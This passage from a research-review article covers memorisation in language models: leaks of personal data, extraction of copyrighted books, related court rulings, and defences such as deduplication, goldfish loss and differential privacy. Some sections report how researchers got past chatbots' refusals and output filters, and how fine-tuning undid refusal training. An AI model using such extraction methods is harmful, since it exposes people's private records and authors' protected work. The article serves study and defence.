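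Cooper and colleagues show why a comparison with unseen text matters. They found a short prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and another that made it produce a sentence a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model's training. The procedure therefore can't distinguish a memorised quotation from a new one. For a fair comparison, they also require that the unseen text has no near-copies in the training data.

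The *Hubble* experiments meet this standard for invented people, because Wei and colleagues chose at random whose biographies to plant in the training data. Each biography also contained a long random identifier that a model could not guess from the person's name or address. The researchers found that models memorised some kinds of detail, including email addresses, differently from others, so a model can retain one fact from a record without retaining another.

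These studies suggest that many of a model's correct answers about people who appear rarely in the training data are guesses, while memorization accounts for more of the correct answers about people whose details recur. Deduplication can reduce only the memorized answers, because a model will still guess ines.marlow@gmail.com for Ines Marlow even if her details never appeared in its training data.

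### Leaks that an exact-match test misses

Most people ask a chatbot questions instead of giving it the first half of a document. *Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* tests whether personal data can be extracted in a setting closer to this. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies, trained them to follow instructions, and then tried several ways of extracting the personal details. Models that had better memorised the biographies word for word did not necessarily reveal more in conversation. Details were easier to extract from a model that was better at using what it had learned, even when that model was smaller.

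A developer who measures only verbatim repetition could therefore misjudge how deduplication affects privacy. Removing exact copies might make a model much less able to recite a biography, even though it still learns the person's employer and date of birth from the remaining versions. The paraphrased biographies in *Hubble* had much the same effect.

Exact matching also misses text that a model has only partly memorised. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, estimate that existing extraction methods leave around 90% of partly memorised training data unexplored, partly because they rely on greedy decoding. Blocking exact copies as the model writes doesn't solve the problem either. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* shows that asking for the text in a slightly different style can get around such a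 filter.

In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 papers on privacy in machine learning and concluded that memorisation gets too much attention compared with other risks. These include the way companies collect data, leaks from material that users give a model during a conversation, and models that infer private facts about people from other text. Cleaning the training corpus would do little about most of these risks.

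### Fine-tuning on patient notes, emails and chats

Hospitals and companies often fine-tune a released model, training it further on a smaller collection of their own data. These collections usually contain many versions of the same person's record, such as copied clinical notes and quoted emails.

The number of passes through the training data may matter as much as the number of versions of a record. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models for 10 to 25 epochs. A name that occurs once in a dataset therefore goes through the model 10 to 25 times, and deduplication does not reduce that number.

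*TRAP* measured memorisation during this kind of training, using student essays, invented job applications and medical case reports. Memorisation kept rising after the models had stopped improving on new text, and levelled off only after about ten times as many epochs. Stopping training when a model did best on new text prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details. In the medical set, every patient had an identifier that occurred in exactly one training example. Deduplication would have had no repeated identifiers to remove, yet the models could still learn which patient had which diagnosis.

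Szep and colleagues used real hospital records, including 26,306 German discharge summaries. Their main model, Llama 3.2 1B, learned to write follow-up plans that did not contain patients' names, though the summaries it read did. To recover each name, the researchers gave the model the 50 tokens before it and, in a stronger attack, the name's first letter as well. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but models memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher.

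This is weak evidence that repetition matters little in fine-tuning, because the count included any name in the dataset, even if it was not the right patient's. By that measure, the original Llama model, which had not been trained on the records, produced 3,974 different names from the hospital's files, and the fine-tuned model produced 4,453. Most of the matches must therefore be common names that a model would produce anyway. How often a surname appears is also different from how many copies of a record exist, and deduplication reduces only the number of copies.

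A planted-text experiment gives clearer evidence on the effect of repetition. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added records for 100 more patients, each prescribed a made-up medicine that appeared in no other patient's record. They divided the 100 patients into five groups, whose records occurred 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, and fine-tuned two models with 4 billion and 20 billion parameters for two epochs. More copies generally led to more leakage, both when the researchers gave a model the start of the record and when they asked which medicine the patient had been prescribed. Removing names and addresses gave little protection, because the medicine stayed in the text.

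The same study compared training repeatedly on one version of each record with training on several reworded versions. In one condition, a language model reworded every record once and the researchers trained on the result for five epochs. In another, it reworded every record five separate times and they trained on all five versions for one epoch. The two approaches scored about the same on privacy and on the trained model's usefulness. Varying the wording therefore gave no clear protection, and clinical notes that give the same information in different words may be about as risky as one note repeated.

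Fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model has already memorised. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models trained further on medical text, then fine-tuned for particular tasks, kept a substantial part of what they had memorised from that text, including standard disclaimers and potentially sensitive clinical information. Li, Chen and colleagues found in *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) that further training can make personal details easier to recover again. A hospital that deduplicates its own notes therefore doesn't remove what the model memorised in earlier training.

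Conversations with chatbots are another source of near-copies. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) gives the example of somebody who updates tax documents with an AI assistant every month. The article comes from Imperial College London, where Shilov and colleagues did their work on altered copies. By the GPT-Neo estimate, if each later version differed from the first in 10% of its tokens, a year's 12 versions would count as about eight exact copies of the first. This is an extrapolation, since Shilov and colleagues didn't test chats.

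Wei and colleagues planted exact copies of chats in the training data for *Hubble*. Each chat had an invented username and reflected a particular personality. A model given the username and ten possible personalities chose little better than at random. When it was instead given the personality and ten usernames, the best result was 34% correct, compared with 10% for guessing, on chats with 64 copies. So a model can connect a user with facts that the chats only imply, but in this test the connection was weak and required many copies.

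### Whether regulators accept deduplication

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, addressed memorisation in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting that data, or obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Authorities must judge this case by case, considering the means people are reasonably likely to use. Careful preparation of the training data and tests of how well the finished model resists attack both count in a developer's favour. The opinion doesn't treat any one technique as enough, so deduplication alone would not meet its standard.

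The opinion gives no numerical limit for "insignificant". The low recovery rate for Enron addresses that occur once might or might not qualify as insignificant, depending on how many people it affects and how hard the attack is. The rate for frequently repeated addresses would be much harder to defend.

Some legal commentators want regulators to require less. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Memorization, Disclosure, and the Limits of Privacy Law* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as verbatim or nearly verbatim reproduction that typically requires targeted or adversarial prompts. It warns that rules that ignore such distinctions could discourage valuable technology while preventing only marginal harms. Luo and colleagues' results support this view for contact details scattered across the web.

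The objection that an attacker needs the text preceding a private record is less convincing for a model fine-tuned on hospital notes. A stranger is unlikely to have the 50 tokens before a patient's name, but someone with an anonymised copy of the records would have them. Szep and colleagues designed their attack around such a person.

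## Copyrighted text in released models

A popular novel, song or news story can have thousands of copies, most of them partial or slightly different, while a private record may have only a handful. Publishers issue new editions of a novel, reviewers quote it, teachers post chapters and fan sites collect its best lines. These copies all repeat some of the same protected wording, and document matching leaves most of them in the corpus.

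Partial copies have low Jaccard similarity to the full work, just as a private record does to a longer page that contains it. A page with one 4,000-word chapter of an 80,000-word novel scores 0.05 against the whole book, although all of its text is in the book (a containment of 1). A volume of three equally long novels scores at most 0.33 against any one of them. Even a complete American edition would score only 0.78 on five-word shingles if it changed one word in forty. Two web pages that share a 250-word song lyric and each add 150 words of their own score 0.45. Sequence-level deduplication can cut the shared lyric or chapter, but it misses the many famous quotations shorter than 50 tokens.

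Models learn passages from such scattered copies. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports a test of Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. The model could complete text in only four small areas of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them famous quotations, including a passage from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study had all memorised the same two passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain well-known lines with many copies online.

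Llama 3.1 70B's memorisation of *1984* suggests that copies from other sources can also help a model memorise whole books. The researchers took their texts from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta also used to train its Llama models. The Books3 file of *1984* includes an editor's foreword and an appendix. The model had memorised almost all of the novel, but not the foreword or the appendix. If that file had been the only source, all three would have appeared equally often in training, so the difference probably comes from other copies of the novel without the extra material.

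### Books in open-weight models

The same study covers 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 200 books. The researchers picked half the books at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls inside at least one continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

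| Model | *Harry Potter*, probability at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

*Harry Potter* here means the first book in the series, and *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. With a minimum probability of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* rises to 96.3%. Given only the first few words, the model also generated the entire book, with a similarity to the original of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match.

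Most books resembled *Sandman Slim*. Both large Llama models in the table had coverage below 2% for most of the 200 books, and Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages. A model with an average that low can still have memorised an entire novel, which matters in copyright cases because courts usually judge infringement one work at a time.

Coverage can also be low because the prompt is short. For *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80% with 800.

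Popularity probably explains at least part of why one novel is at 91% and another below 1%, because popular books have more copies and quotations outside Books3. Presence in Books3 can't explain the gap, since all the Llama models trained on that collection. Differences between models are harder to interpret, because the models differ in their training data and in much else besides deduplication. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about half of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other developers, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had memorised 3.9% and 5.8%.

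### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies that sell access to a model usually train it to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages, and may also filter its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted words only from near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The table gives the most they recovered from the first *Harry Potter* book in a single run.

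| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% covers only what it produced before refusing, and it may have memorised far more. The settings also differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the results to rank them.

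Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of three other books: *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States, and *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain there. But most runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily. A random sample of books would presumably give much lower figures. The test failed at the first step on all four models for a novel published after their training, as expected.

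A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

### Recall after fine-tuning

A model that refuses to reproduce a book may still have memorised it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to write passages from plot summaries, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books, by 47 authors, that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced at most 26 consecutive words from any of them. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words.

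The text must have come mostly from the models' original training. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce passages by more than 30 other authors. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well, but fine-tuning on artificial stories had little effect. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released both before and after training it to follow instructions, shows the same pattern. The version without instruction training reproduced as much as 92% of a test book. The version with it reproduced between 10% and 25%, which rose to between 50% and 80% after fine-tuning.

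These percentages include matches as short as five words. When the researchers fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, average coverage was 48.5%, but 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of the coverage, or roughly 3% of the average book's text. Models often produce short runs by chance, as Cooper and colleagues showed with ten-token continuations of Wikipedia articles. The evidence is much stronger for particular books, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where runs of at least 50 words in GPT-4o's output covered 69% of the text.

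Liu and colleagues also looked for the source of the memorised text. They searched two web corpora, totalling more than 8 trillion tokens, for the 50 longest passages recovered from each book. About 90% of passages longer than 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% had no match when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation. The researchers emphasise the passages missing from the corpora, and the presence of 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or the pirate library LibGen, as evidence that developers trained on complete books. They may well be right, but they also found most of the longest passages on the web in slightly altered form.

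Differences in case and punctuation are easy to remove before comparing texts, so a careful pipeline could find these copies if they were whole documents. The search recorded whether a passage occurred but not how often, so it can't show how much repetition remained. More popular books had higher coverage, though, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of ratings on the book site Goodreads.

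### What the book tests leave open about deduplication

Neither the open-weight tests nor the commercial ones compared two versions of a model that differed only in deduplication. The researchers knew that Llama and Pythia had trained on Books3, but not whether DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 had. They had no access to the commercial models' training data.

A model's ability to recite a novel therefore doesn't show that deduplication failed. The developer may have deduplicated its web pages but not its books, or repeated good books on purpose, as Ai2 did with highly rated web pages. A large model might also memorise parts of a book from a few passes over a single copy. A low score for an obscure novel doesn't show that deduplication worked either, because there may never have been many copies of it. The results do show that whatever cleaning these developers did was not enough to stop their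 models from memorising some popular books.

### Removing a text and training again

An experiment with smaller models comes closer to this. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025; a different Liu) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded when it reproduced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of these 50-token texts. The researchers then deleted every exact occurrence of the completed texts from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

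The new model still completed about 40% of the texts, or roughly 60,000. A much stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token window that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the texts, reduced this to about 1%. That filter also deleted 31% of the corpus, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. The percentages were similar across model sizes.

To find out why deleted texts came back, the researchers picked a few at random and searched the training data for passages fewer than 20 edits away. They found near-copies of every one. The search took too much computation to run on more, so this is weak evidence about the remaining thousands. If they had checked ten texts, for example, and found near-copies of all ten, the true share could still be as low as 74%. Twenty edits is also a generous limit for a text of 50 tokens.

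The drop from 40% to 1% is better evidence that leftover copies explain most of the completions, because the strict filter removed near-copies and shorter overlaps along with the exact text. Some of the drop may come from training on less data. The texts the model could still complete after the strict filter were mainly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without memorising them.

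Many of the texts that survived the exact filter were standard web wording, such as plant descriptions, pages about surnames and publishers' blurbs, though some were famous quotations. Because these texts resemble templates more than chapters of a novel, the 40% figure is a poor estimate of how much of a deleted book a model would still recite. It does show that a model can still complete a popular text after one exact version is deleted from its training data.

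In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a text from altered copies without ever seeing it intact. They took three recent texts of about 250 tokens, one from a New York Times article, and fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 altered versions of each. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the texts when random tokens had replaced about half the words in every version. Larger models generally did better. Models mostly failed to learn the texts from versions that kept only separate 25-token pieces.

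This result shows that near-copies alone can be enough for a model to repeat a passage verbatim, which the canary experiments by Shilov and colleagues could not show because one copy of each passage was always intact. However, it took hundreds of altered copies in a short burst of training, while most articles or records have only a few scattered versions.

Cooper and colleagues object to using such results as evidence against extraction tests. They argue that a text with near-copies in the training data is in effect part of that data, so a model that completes it may have memorised it. The two groups disagree less than this suggests. In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (2025), a set of slides on the experiment, Liu still counts completing a text as strong evidence that the model trained on it in some form. This matters to copyright owners because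 a developer could truthfully report that its training data contains no exact match for a work its model can reproduce.

### Memorised works in court

Courts have disagreed about whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for music, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court held that memorising the lyrics in the model and producing them in response to a prompt were both acts of reproduction. A legal exception for text and data mining covered the preparation of the training data but not the training itself.

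The court inferred memorisation by comparing lyrics in the training data with the models' output. PwC's *LG München* explains that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Researchers use the same reasoning in extraction tests. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before a higher court.

The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) reports that the company may no longer use certain songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again found that the model contained copies, and compared it to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a work with some loss of detail.

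In Getty Images v. Stability AI, England's High Court found in November 2025 that an image generator did not itself store its training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, whose authors include a copyright scholar, argues that evidence of copies in the weights might have changed that result.

American courts have so far looked more at what models produce. In 2025, judges in Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta held that training on books could be fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office also counted effective safeguards against infringing output in a developer's favour.

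An output filter may help an American fair-use defence, but by the Munich court's reasoning the copy inside the model would still infringe. Deduplication could help in both countries, but only for works that it keeps the model from memorising.

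## Stricter matching and other protections, with their costs

To make a model repeat less of its training data, a developer can search harder for copies, remove personal details from the remaining text, or change how the model trains. Each remedy catches different copies. Adding bands to locality-sensitive hashing recovers pairs it missed by chance, but does little to find a record that was heavily edited or is inside a longer page.

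### More bands, lower thresholds and shorter shingles

When a developer asks the datasketch library for a threshold of 0.8 with 128 hash functions, the library uses 9 bands of 13 values, which find only 40% of pairs with that similarity. Using 60 bands of the same length would find 1 − (1 − 0.8¹³)⁶⁰, or about 97%, of them.

| Similarity of the pair | Found with 9 bands | Found with 60 bands |
|---|---|---|
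| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 8% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 93% | nearly 100% |

The larger setting uses 780 hash functions instead of 117, so it requires nearly seven times as much hashing to compute the signatures. It also produces nearly seven times as many candidate pairs that are dissimilar. These only add processing time if the pipeline checks candidates before deleting anything. Without that check, it would remove 44% of pairs at 0.7 similarity, including many pages that merely share a template.

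Storage is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Khan and colleagues replaced the usual index with Bloom filters, which are arrays of bits that record which band keys have occurred without storing the keys. A lookup always finds a key that was added but sometimes also matches one that wasn't, so the filters can cause wrongful deletions but no additional misses. For 5 billion documents and nine bands, they estimate that an ordinary index would take 23 terabytes and the filters would take 0.16 to 0.43 terabytes, depending on the error rate. Even at the highest of these error rates, 1 in 100,000, the filters would wrongly delete at most about 50,000 documents. By the paper's formula, 60 filters with that same overall error rate would need about 1.2 terabytes.

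Yang and colleagues use sorted files that take eight bytes per band for each document, so 60 bands would need 2.4 terabytes. They point out that Bloom filters make more errors once a corpus grows larger than the developer planned for, a problem that sorted files avoid.

Comparing every pair of documents is still impractical for large datasets. It took Bore and colleagues five days for three million documents, while LSH took two hours. The work grows with the square of the number of documents, so 5 billion would take the same machine about 38,000 years. Bore and colleagues' own graph-based system, FOLD, is up to eight times as fast as LSH but finds slightly fewer duplicates. It may also need a lot of memory. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a graph index chosen to imitate FOLD's passed 900 gigabytes at 449 million documents.

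Adding more bands barely helps find copies far below the threshold. A 100-token record with ten random changes has a similarity of about 0.41 to the original, and 60 bands of 13 would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding the match. Using shorter bands, such as 50 bands of 4, would raise that chance to 76%, but would also produce many more false candidates. If common menus and notices gave a page a similarity of 0.1 with one in a thousand of 5 billion other pages, the bands of 4 would produce about 25,000 false candidates to check for that page alone.

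The developer would also have to lower the check's threshold to about 0.4 for this record, or 0.3 if the changes are evenly spaced. At 0.3, two 600-token pages with completely different articles count as duplicates if they share 300 tokens of menus and notices. Removing the menus and notices first would avoid some of these errors.

Matching at a lower threshold also takes longer. Khan and colleagues' ordinary index took 14 hours to process 39 million documents with a threshold of 0.8 and 128 hash functions. It took 37 hours in a newer version of the paper, which used a threshold of 0.5 and 256 functions, although the software may also have changed. The newer version estimates that the index would need 277 terabytes for 5 billion documents. That seems ten times too high, because its estimate for 100 billion documents, 20 times as many, is only twice as large.

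With shorter shingles, two documents can differ by more edits and still match at the same threshold, because each changed token affects fewer shingles. In the newer tests by Khan and colleagues, single-word shingles and a threshold of 0.5 worked best but still missed between 10% and 30% of the duplicates. Single-word shingles ignore word order, and short shingles in general make form letters look more alike. Two 300-token hospital letters that differ in seven separate places score 0.79 with five-token shingles and 0.87 with three-token ones. With a threshold between those scores, switching to three-token shingles would delete one patient's letter as a copy of another's.

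Khan, Bore and their colleagues tested how well these systems find duplicates but did not measure how much a model memorises afterwards. The canary experiments suggest that catching copies with up to ten changes in 100 tokens would help, because each adds at least about 60% as much to memorisation as an exact copy does. The benefit of a lower threshold in full training is untested.

### Matching passages instead of documents

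None of these settings detects a short record that appears on two otherwise different pages. Sequence-level deduplication can, and lowering its minimum match from 50 tokens to 20 would catch many more edited copies. With ten random changes in a 100-token passage, about 81% of copies still share an unbroken run of 20 tokens with the original, while fewer than 1% share a run of 50.

The table gives the maximum number of evenly spaced changes each rule tolerates in a 100-token passage. The single-token row assumes the passage contains no repeated tokens.

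| Matching rule | Changes tolerated | Works inside a longer page? | What it may wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity 0.8, five-token shingles | 2 | No | Form letters to different people |
| Similarity 0.5, five-token shingles | 6 | No | Pages that share two-thirds of their wording |
| Similarity 0.8, three-token shingles | 3 | No | Form letters with details in more places |
| Similarity 0.8, single tokens | 11 | No | Texts that use the same words in another order |
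| Shared run of 50 tokens | 1 | Yes | Long quotations and legal notices |
| Shared run of 20 tokens | 4 | Yes | Short quotations and stock phrases |

A sequence-level tool cuts only the matching run of tokens, so it might remove 25 tokens from the middle of an edited clinical note and leave the patient's name and diagnosis on either side. Shilov and colleagues warn that such cuts can make documents incoherent and that strict settings may remove a lot of valuable text. In their SlimPajama simulation, a 20-token rule still left many heavily edited copies.

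The best evidence on the trade-off comes from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues. After they applied a five-token filter, a retrained model could complete almost none of the deleted texts, but the filter removed 31% of the corpus. They did not test a 20-token rule, which would presumably delete less of the corpus but leave the model able to complete more of the texts.

A more precise approach, called *near-duplicate text alignment*, searches for pairs of similar passages, wherever they start and end. Given a query, it returns every passage in a corpus whose similarity to the query passes a threshold. *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity* (2025) explains that this requires a lot of computation because the number of possible passages grows with the square of a document's length.

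Cutting documents into fixed blocks would take less computation, but the blocks rarely line up. If two 100-token blocks cover the same text but one starts 25 tokens later, they share 75 tokens and score only 0.59. Classical alignment programs avoid this problem by finding the best-matching regions of two texts. But the computation usually grows with the product of the texts' lengths, and *FindMyText* (2026), a paper on finding a given text inside web corpora, concludes that these programs cannot scale to large collections.

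*LSHAlign* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) finds all similar passages in a pair of texts by grouping stretches that have the same hash signature and storing each group compactly. The expected time and memory, not counting the space for the results, grow with the combined length of the texts instead of the product of their lengths. The method is at least several times faster than earlier ones. It could catch the edited record inside a longer page, which document matching and 50-token matching both miss.

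It would also find every disclaimer and standard contract clause, so a developer would still need a rule for what to delete. Weighted similarity might help because it can count some tokens more than others. If a rare surname counted more than "we are writing to inform you", letters to different patients would look less alike. No one has tested whether removing passages found this way reduces memorisation in a large model.

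### Matching by meaning

Neural encoders compare embeddings, so they can catch scanned, abridged and paraphrased copies that share too few shingles for hashing to match. On old newspapers, they agreed with human judgement much better than hashing did. An encoder trained on several languages could also match translations. However, this approach requires running a neural network over every document, which Khan and colleagues consider a significant amount of computation for SemDeDup (semantic deduplication).

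SemDeDup removes documents whose embeddings are close together. According to Shilov and colleagues, its developers reported efficiency gains of up to 15% for smaller language models, and better results than exact deduplication. These results measure how well the models learn from a given amount of training, and don't directly measure memorisation. Shilov and colleagues suspect that stricter matching of wording would bring larger gains, because models in their canary experiments memorised wording more than meaning.

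With a loose threshold, matching by meaning would also remove one of two independently written texts, such as two journalists' reports of the same trial or two doctors' descriptions of the same disease. These deletions do little to prevent verbatim regurgitation, because paraphrases add much less to memorisation than exact copies do. They could do more to protect private facts, since the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model learned people's details from paraphrased biographies almost as well as from exact copies.

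### Removing personal details

Developers can also leave the copies in place and replace names, addresses and phone numbers before training. This catches a short detail repeated on otherwise different pages, which deduplication usually misses, and it works whether a detail occurs once or sixty times. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss open model whose developers filtered the training data for personal information and let authors opt out.

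The detection software misses some real contact details and flags some harmless strings. More than half of the detections that Subramani and colleagues checked by hand were false alarms, so replacing everything their program flagged would have altered more harmless strings than real contact details.

Programs that remove personal details from text also miss some. Shilov and colleagues note that automatic name recognition is imperfect, that what counts as personal depends on the context, and that models trained on cleaned text remain open to privacy attacks. A program that fails to recognise an unusual surname in one of ten near-duplicate versions of a clinical note will probably fail in the other nine too.

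A record can remain identifiable even after every name is removed, for example through unique medicines like those in the planted-record experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Removing identifiers also doesn't protect copyrighted text, because most of a novel remains after its characters' names are removed.

### Training that leaves out some tokens

*Goldfish loss* changes the training objective instead of the data. The model reads every token but isn't trained to predict some of them. A hash of the preceding tokens determines which ones to skip, so training skips the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage. The model must guess those tokens to reproduce the passage. If training skips one token in four, a 50-token passage has about 12 gaps. A model that guesses each correctly half the time would fill all 12 correctly about once in 4,000 attempts.

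*Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduced the method with a deliberately extreme test. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. The model memorised 84 articles word for word with ordinary training, and none when one token in four was left out. The model trained with the omissions still learned scattered fragments, matching about twice as much of the articles' text as a model that had never seen them.

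*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports later tests of goldfish loss on larger models, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, in which training omitted half the tokens. Exact reproduction of the test articles fell to about the level for articles not used in the test. Goldfish loss can't remove what a model learned earlier, and exact reproduction rose slightly as the 405-billion-parameter model continued training, probably because it had already memorised some of Wikipedia.

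Leaving out half of the tokens wastes much of the training data, but leaving out far fewer can be enough for long passages. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) used Goldfish loss to leave out just 2%. The researchers scored each output by the longest sequence of tokens it shared with the original, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, as a fraction of the original's length. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary training scored above 0.95 on most test passages. The same model trained with Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4 and did about as well on general benchmarks.

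The Apertus developers used the method in full training runs of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on up to 15 trillion tokens. They planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, up to 128 times each. Both models scored about 0.18 on the same measure regardless of how often a passage had occurred, and about the same on unrelated Gutenberg texts. The 70-billion-parameter model tended to repeat itself with greedy decoding, which could lower the score artificially, but its randomly sampled text scored just as low.

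The models still reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted passages with a score of at least 0.7. All 22 were from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution, which also occur many times elsewhere in the training data. The developers traced the problem to small formatting differences between near-copies. Apertus used a hash of the previous 50 tokens to choose which tokens to omit, so a single extra line break changes the choice for the next 50 tokens. The model then learns from the web version the tokens that were omitted from the Gutenberg version.

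If training omits one token in k, and each of n versions of a text omits a different random selection, the model never learns to predict 1/kⁿ of the tokens. For one token in four, that share is 25% with one version, 6% with two and 1.6% with three. If versions of a patient summary differed every ten tokens, each would get a new selection almost throughout, so after ten versions there would be practically no tokens the model hadn't learned to predict.

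Goldfish loss therefore fails on the same kind of copy that 50-token matching misses. Standardising line breaks and removing near-copies first should help. Hashing fewer preceding tokens, such as the 13 in *Democratizing AI*, would also limit the effect of each change, but not enough for a record with edits every ten tokens.

The method is also poorly suited to short private details when it omits few tokens. A ten-token phone number has an 82% chance of having no tokens omitted if the method omits 2% of tokens, and a 6% chance if it omits 25%. The Apertus test used long literary passages, so it gives little indication of how well the method protects contact details.

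Shilov and colleagues expect a similar problem with unlearning, which tries to remove particular records from a trained model. Developers usually give an unlearning method a list of exact texts and test it on those same texts. If the model was also trained on nine edited versions of a record, unlearning only the listed version may leave much of the record recoverable.

### Differential privacy and repeated records

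Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's influence on every training step and adding random noise. Suppose S and S′ are datasets that differ in one example, A is the training procedure and O is any set of possible outcomes. The guarantee is

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ

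where a smaller ε means stronger privacy and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 1, and ignoring δ, one record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. This covers records that occur only once, which deduplication can't protect, and it holds for any attack on the finished model.

However, the guarantee applies to each example rather than each person. If the corpus contains ten versions of a patient's summary, taking the patient out means removing ten examples, which raises the limit from a factor of 2.7 to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A version with ten changed tokens may add only 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, but it still counts as a full example in the formula. The actual leak may be much smaller than the limit, but a limit of 22,000 guarantees the patient very little protection.

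To bring the patient's factor back to 2.7, the developer could set ε to 0.1 for each example. In the basic methods this takes ten times as much noise, which makes the model less accurate. If deduplication leaves only two or three of the ten versions, the factor falls to between 7 and 20 without adding noise. The two methods therefore work best together. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) argues that differentially private training is effective only on deduplicated data.

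The same paper shows that deduplication can itself leak information, because whether one document stays in the corpus depends on which others are there. Someone who adds text resembling a suspected record, and later finds that the model never learned the added text, can infer that the record was in the corpus and caused the added text to be removed.

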